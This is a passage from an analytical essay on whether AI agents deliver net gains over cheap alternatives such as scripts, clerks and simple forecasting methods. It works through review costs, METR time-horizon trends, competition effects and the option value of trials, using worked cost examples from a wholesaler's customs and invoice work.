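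Meeting one of these conditions can partly make up for missing another. Radiologists are expensive, but screening programs already employed them. Checking a new mathematical proof adds work, but a machine does nearly all of it. OpenAI's agents don't have either advantage on every task, because their tasks range from code that a program can test to research ideas that only an experienced person can judge. The company would learn more about its net gain by recording review time separately for each kind of task than by averaging success rates over all of them.

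## How far the comparison with funds and forecasters applies to AI agents

Someone who knows the record of active funds and elaborate forecasts might argue about agents as follows.

1. The user could choose the cheap alternative instead of the agent.
2. The agent's value is therefore what it adds to that alternative.
3. Every cost needed to make the agent's output usable counts against it.
4. In fund management and forecasting, complex methods usually fail this test.
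5. People should therefore presume that agents fail it too, until someone shows otherwise.

Statements 1 to 3 are accounting rules, and they apply to agents as much as to funds. The inference from the record of funds and forecasters to a presumption about agents is much weaker.

### Rules that apply to any purchase

The accounting rules don't depend on how financial markets work, so a restaurant could use them to decide whether to buy a dishwasher or keep washing up by hand. But a careless version of them can bias the comparison against the agent.

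An agent can add value even if it does not beat the alternative, because the user can often use both. Suppose the wholesaler forecasts weekly sales by exponential smoothing, with a typical error of 20 crates, and an agent's forecasts have a typical error of 30. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, an average that gives smoothing 69% of the weight has a typical error of about 17 crates, a sixth less than smoothing alone. If both methods tend to make the same mistakes, the improvement is smaller or disappears, which may be why most AI forecasts on ForecastBench added so little to the market price.

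Because the evaluator counts every cost under the rules, the evaluator also has to count every benefit. An agent that decides refunds overnight gives shops an answer by morning. If that keeps a customer who brings in $300 of profit a month, the $300 belongs in the gross gain, even though accuracy scores don't measure it. Sellers can easily invent such benefits, so the wholesaler should check whether shops that get faster answers order more.

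### What failure rates in other fields imply

The claim that active methods usually fail to beat cheap passive baselines fits equity funds better than forecasting. Although only 7.5% of teams in the M5 competition beat the best simple method, the leading teams beat it comfortably, and the best AI forecasters now match professionals on Metaculus.

Equity funds also fail partly for a reason that doesn't apply to most office work. By Sharpe's arithmetic, one investor's excess return is another's shortfall, so higher costs must leave active investors behind passive ones on average. But if a thousand wholesalers each save $17 on a customs form, none of them takes the money from another, so all of them could succeed or all could fail. The share of funds that beat an index therefore can't be used to estimate the share of agents that beat a script.

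Some of the work people give to agents, such as trading and litigation, is a contest, though. If both sides in a lawsuit buy agents that strengthen their arguments equally, neither becomes more likely to win, and both have paid for an agent. The experience of fund investors is a better guide to this kind of work.

Ordinary competition between firms can be mistaken for a contest. Suppose wholesalers charge customers $110 for customs paperwork that costs them $100. They all adopt an agent that cuts the cost to $83, and competition then pushes the price down to $93. Each firm still makes $10 per shipment, so its accounts show no benefit. But a firm that went back to using a clerk would lose $7 per shipment. The agent is therefore worth $17 per shipment to each firm that uses it, even though customers receive the saving.

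Forecasters can all be right at once, unlike funds trying to beat the market. Simple forecasting methods do well largely because chance strongly affects outcomes such as next week's sales, and an elaborate method can mistake random variation in old data for a pattern. Agents that predict which customers will pay late probably face the same difficulty. Agents that enter invoices don't have to predict the total, because it is printed on the invoice. They can still lose money, but the forecasting competitions don't show how often that happens.

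It should also be easier to pick a good agent than a good fund. In Berk and Green's model, investors pour money into a successful fund until it loses its advantage. An agent that enters invoices well for one firm doesn't get worse when ten thousand other firms install it, so its results in March are a reasonable guide to April, as long as the supplier hasn't changed the model. A buyer could test five agents, find that four lose money, and keep the fifth. (The buyer should then test the fifth again on new invoices, in case it was just lucky.)

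Measuring the failure rate of agents properly would require a sample of companies that had tried them, including those that gave up, with review time and missed errors counted. Without such a sample, the argument supports only the rule that nobody should credit an agent with an unmeasured net gain. This is a weaker claim than predicting a loss, and it also applies to sceptics, because a firm that rejects an agent without a trial hasn't shown that its script is better.

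### Baselines that other people pay for

A passive alternative may be cheap for its user only because other people do expensive work. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, argue that market prices can't reflect everything traders could find out at a cost. If they did, nobody could earn back the cost of research, so people would stop doing it and prices would no longer reflect what it finds. In their model, informed traders bid up the price of a share when they learn that it will do well. Other investors can infer some of this information from the price, but not all of it, so the informed traders still make enough profit to pay for their research.

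Suppose a share is equally likely to turn out to be worth $90 or $110, and it costs $2 per share to find out which. If nobody does the research, the price is $100, and a trader who pays the $2 can gain $10. As more traders do the research, their buying and selling moves the price closer to the true value, which leaves less profit for each of them. Once the average remaining gap is about $2, more research doesn't pay. Traders who do no research then get a price that is off by about $2 on average instead of $10.

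An index investor relies on these traders, just as someone who copies a crowd forecast relies on the people who researched the question. If every forecaster copied the crowd, the crowd's forecast would stop responding to news. The wholesaler's invoice script has the same weakness on a small scale. It copies account codes the bookkeeper once chose, so it would slowly get worse if nobody classified new products.

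Who paid for the research behind a market price usually makes no difference to a single user, since looking up the price costs the same either way. It matters when the user also pays for the research. Suppose 20 employees each spend an hour a month on a company's internal prediction market for its own sales. At $45 an hour, the market costs $900 a month in staff time, although the company never receives a bill for it. If an AI forecaster costs $300 a month and is nearly as accurate, a company that treats its market as free will keep the more expensive option. If it switches, it can no longer use the market's forecasts to check the AI, so it should still have employees forecast a few of the questions.

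### How quickly a result goes out of date

A firm that finds an agent isn't worth using may have tested a model that is already obsolete. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that models' time horizons, meaning the length of the tasks they complete half the time, double about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

Experts' forecasts can look dated within weeks, and revisions based on one noisy measurement can date quickly too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January prediction that the best time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who works at METR, already thought the forecast much too conservative. In November, METR put the best public models at up to 27 hours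 on a new and harder set of tasks. That is close to the January forecast, though the change of tasks makes the comparison loose.

The growth rate of the time horizons seems more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

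A longer time horizon also doesn't translate into a fixed improvement on a firm's own work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

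Progress on real work may also be slower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's for the same models. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. However, the internal data could understate progress if staff give agents some tasks that nobody could complete, or harder tasks as the agents improve.

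Some of OpenAI's other results changed quickly. Its success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A firm with the same success rates and a break-even point of 30% would have rejected the agent in March and adopted it in October.

However, a better model usually improves the cheap alternative as well. Suppose a new model in the customs example makes fewer of the mistakes that the agent's extra steps used to prevent. The success rate rises from 70% to 85% for the agent and from 68% to 84% for the simple retry method. With the other figures unchanged, the costs are as follows.

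| Cost per shipment | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | $83.00 | $56.00 |
| Retry method | $83.60 | $54.80 |
| Clerk | $100.00 | $100.00 |

The agent's saving over the clerk rises from $17 to $44, but the agent goes from slightly ahead of the retry method to slightly behind it. So a finding that people are cheaper than an agent can go out of date even when a simpler use of the same model is still cheaper than the agent.

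A script that uses no AI doesn't improve in this way, but it can leave the agent very little to gain. The wholesaler's script already enters 950 of its 1,000 invoices, so even a perfect agent that nobody had to check would save only five hours a month more than the script. A negative result caused by this limit will hold until the work itself changes.

In the cost formula, the agent's success rate may change with every new model, whereas the price of the clerk's time and the loss from a held shipment change slowly. A firm that keeps its test cases and records its break-even point can therefore repeat most of an evaluation quickly. It still needs to measure the review time again, since a better agent's remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. It may also need more difficult test cases. In May 2026, METR warned that its own tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

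### Whether better agents will need less review

If the clerk keeps reading every form, review's share of the agent's cost per shipment rises from 30% with the old model to 45% with the new one.

The case for expecting less review is that routine checking stops being worthwhile once an agent is reliable enough. In the customs example, this happens when the agent succeeds more than about 92% of the time. At a 99% success rate, a shipment would cost $9 without review and about $31 with it.

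Firms could also review less work before agents become that reliable, if they learn which tasks are safe to leave unchecked. METR reports that an agent built on GPT-5, given tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that could identify the first group in advance could skip reviewing those tasks, even though the agent's overall success rate was mediocre. METR also expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to those it publishes, but it doesn't measure them at 99% because that would require many more tasks.

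Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organizations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. On this view, a firm may go on checking every form long after errors have become too rare to justify it, because an insurer requires a signature or because nobody has the authority to stop the checks. Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention.

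Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan say that the next step after finding such a bottleneck is to ask whether an institution can safely remove it. When a firm tests an agent by adding it to an old routine, the result depends on both the agent and the routine, and the agent might be worth much more after a reorganization. But reorganizing can help the baseline too. If the wholesaler persuaded its suppliers to use one standard invoice, the agent would make fewer mistakes, and the script might handle 990 invoices instead of 950. A fair comparison would therefore measure both the agent and the script after the change.

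Other writers expect fewer obstacles. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR assessed AI research at Anthropic and saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development). If human review were about to hold everything up, METR should have seen signs of it there. But Anthropic's staff are unusually skilled at using agents, and a program can check much of their work, so the assessment is weaker evidence about an insurance office or a hospital.

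Review will probably shrink faster where it is easier to tell good work from bad. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and they report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading agents. Having one model check another may not close the gap. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR asked them to score philosophical arguments, which is a kind of review. Customs forms have right answers that the authorities eventually reveal, so the wholesaler can measure the error rate and check less as it falls. A consultancy that sells strategic advice may never learn its error rate, so it will have less reason to stop reading what its agents write.

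### Learning and option value

A firm might accept a loss now because its staff learn something from using an agent. Suppose the wholesaler has the agent enter all 1,000 invoices, which at first loses the firm six hours a month, and the bookkeeper's nine hours of oversight fall by 10% each month with practice. The firm first saves time in the twelfth month and has recovered the lost hours by the twenty-ninth. But if oversight never falls below four and a half hours, the firm keeps losing at least an hour and a half every month it uses the agent.

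There are also cheaper ways to learn how the agent fails. The wholesaler could give it only the fifty invoices that the script can't enter, which already comes out slightly ahead before computing costs, and the bookkeeper would still see its failures. Only the extra that the bookkeeper learns from the other 950 can justify the loss from using the agent on all 1,000. Some of what the bookkeeper learns may not stay useful, because a trick for getting good results from one model may not work with the next.

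A trial also gives the firm information, so it can expand the agent's use if the results are good and stop if they aren't. Suppose a trial costs $3,000 and has a 20% chance of revealing an agent that would save $1,000 a month for the next two years. The expected saving is 20% of $24,000, or $4,800, so the firm comes out $1,800 ahead on average after paying for the trial, even though the trial will probably fail. A firm could therefore have good reason to test an agent even if most agents lose money.

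That calculation assumes the firm stops after a bad result. If it instead let a failed agent run for two years, losing $300 a month, the trial would have an expected loss of $3,960. Managers who have publicly backed an agent may find it hard to give it up, and they can excuse a loss indefinitely by saying "we are still learning". Before starting, the firm should write down how much it expects to save or learn, how it will measure this, and the date it will stop if the benefit hasn't appeared.

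The firm can also wait six months. A trial begun then could gain only 18 months of savings, worth $18,000. If better models had doubled the chance of success to 40% by then, the trial's expected value would be 40% of $18,000, minus $3,000, or $4,200, more than twice the value of a trial today. Waiting is less attractive if the firm would need a year to reorganize its work around the agent, because starting later would delay the savings by just as long.
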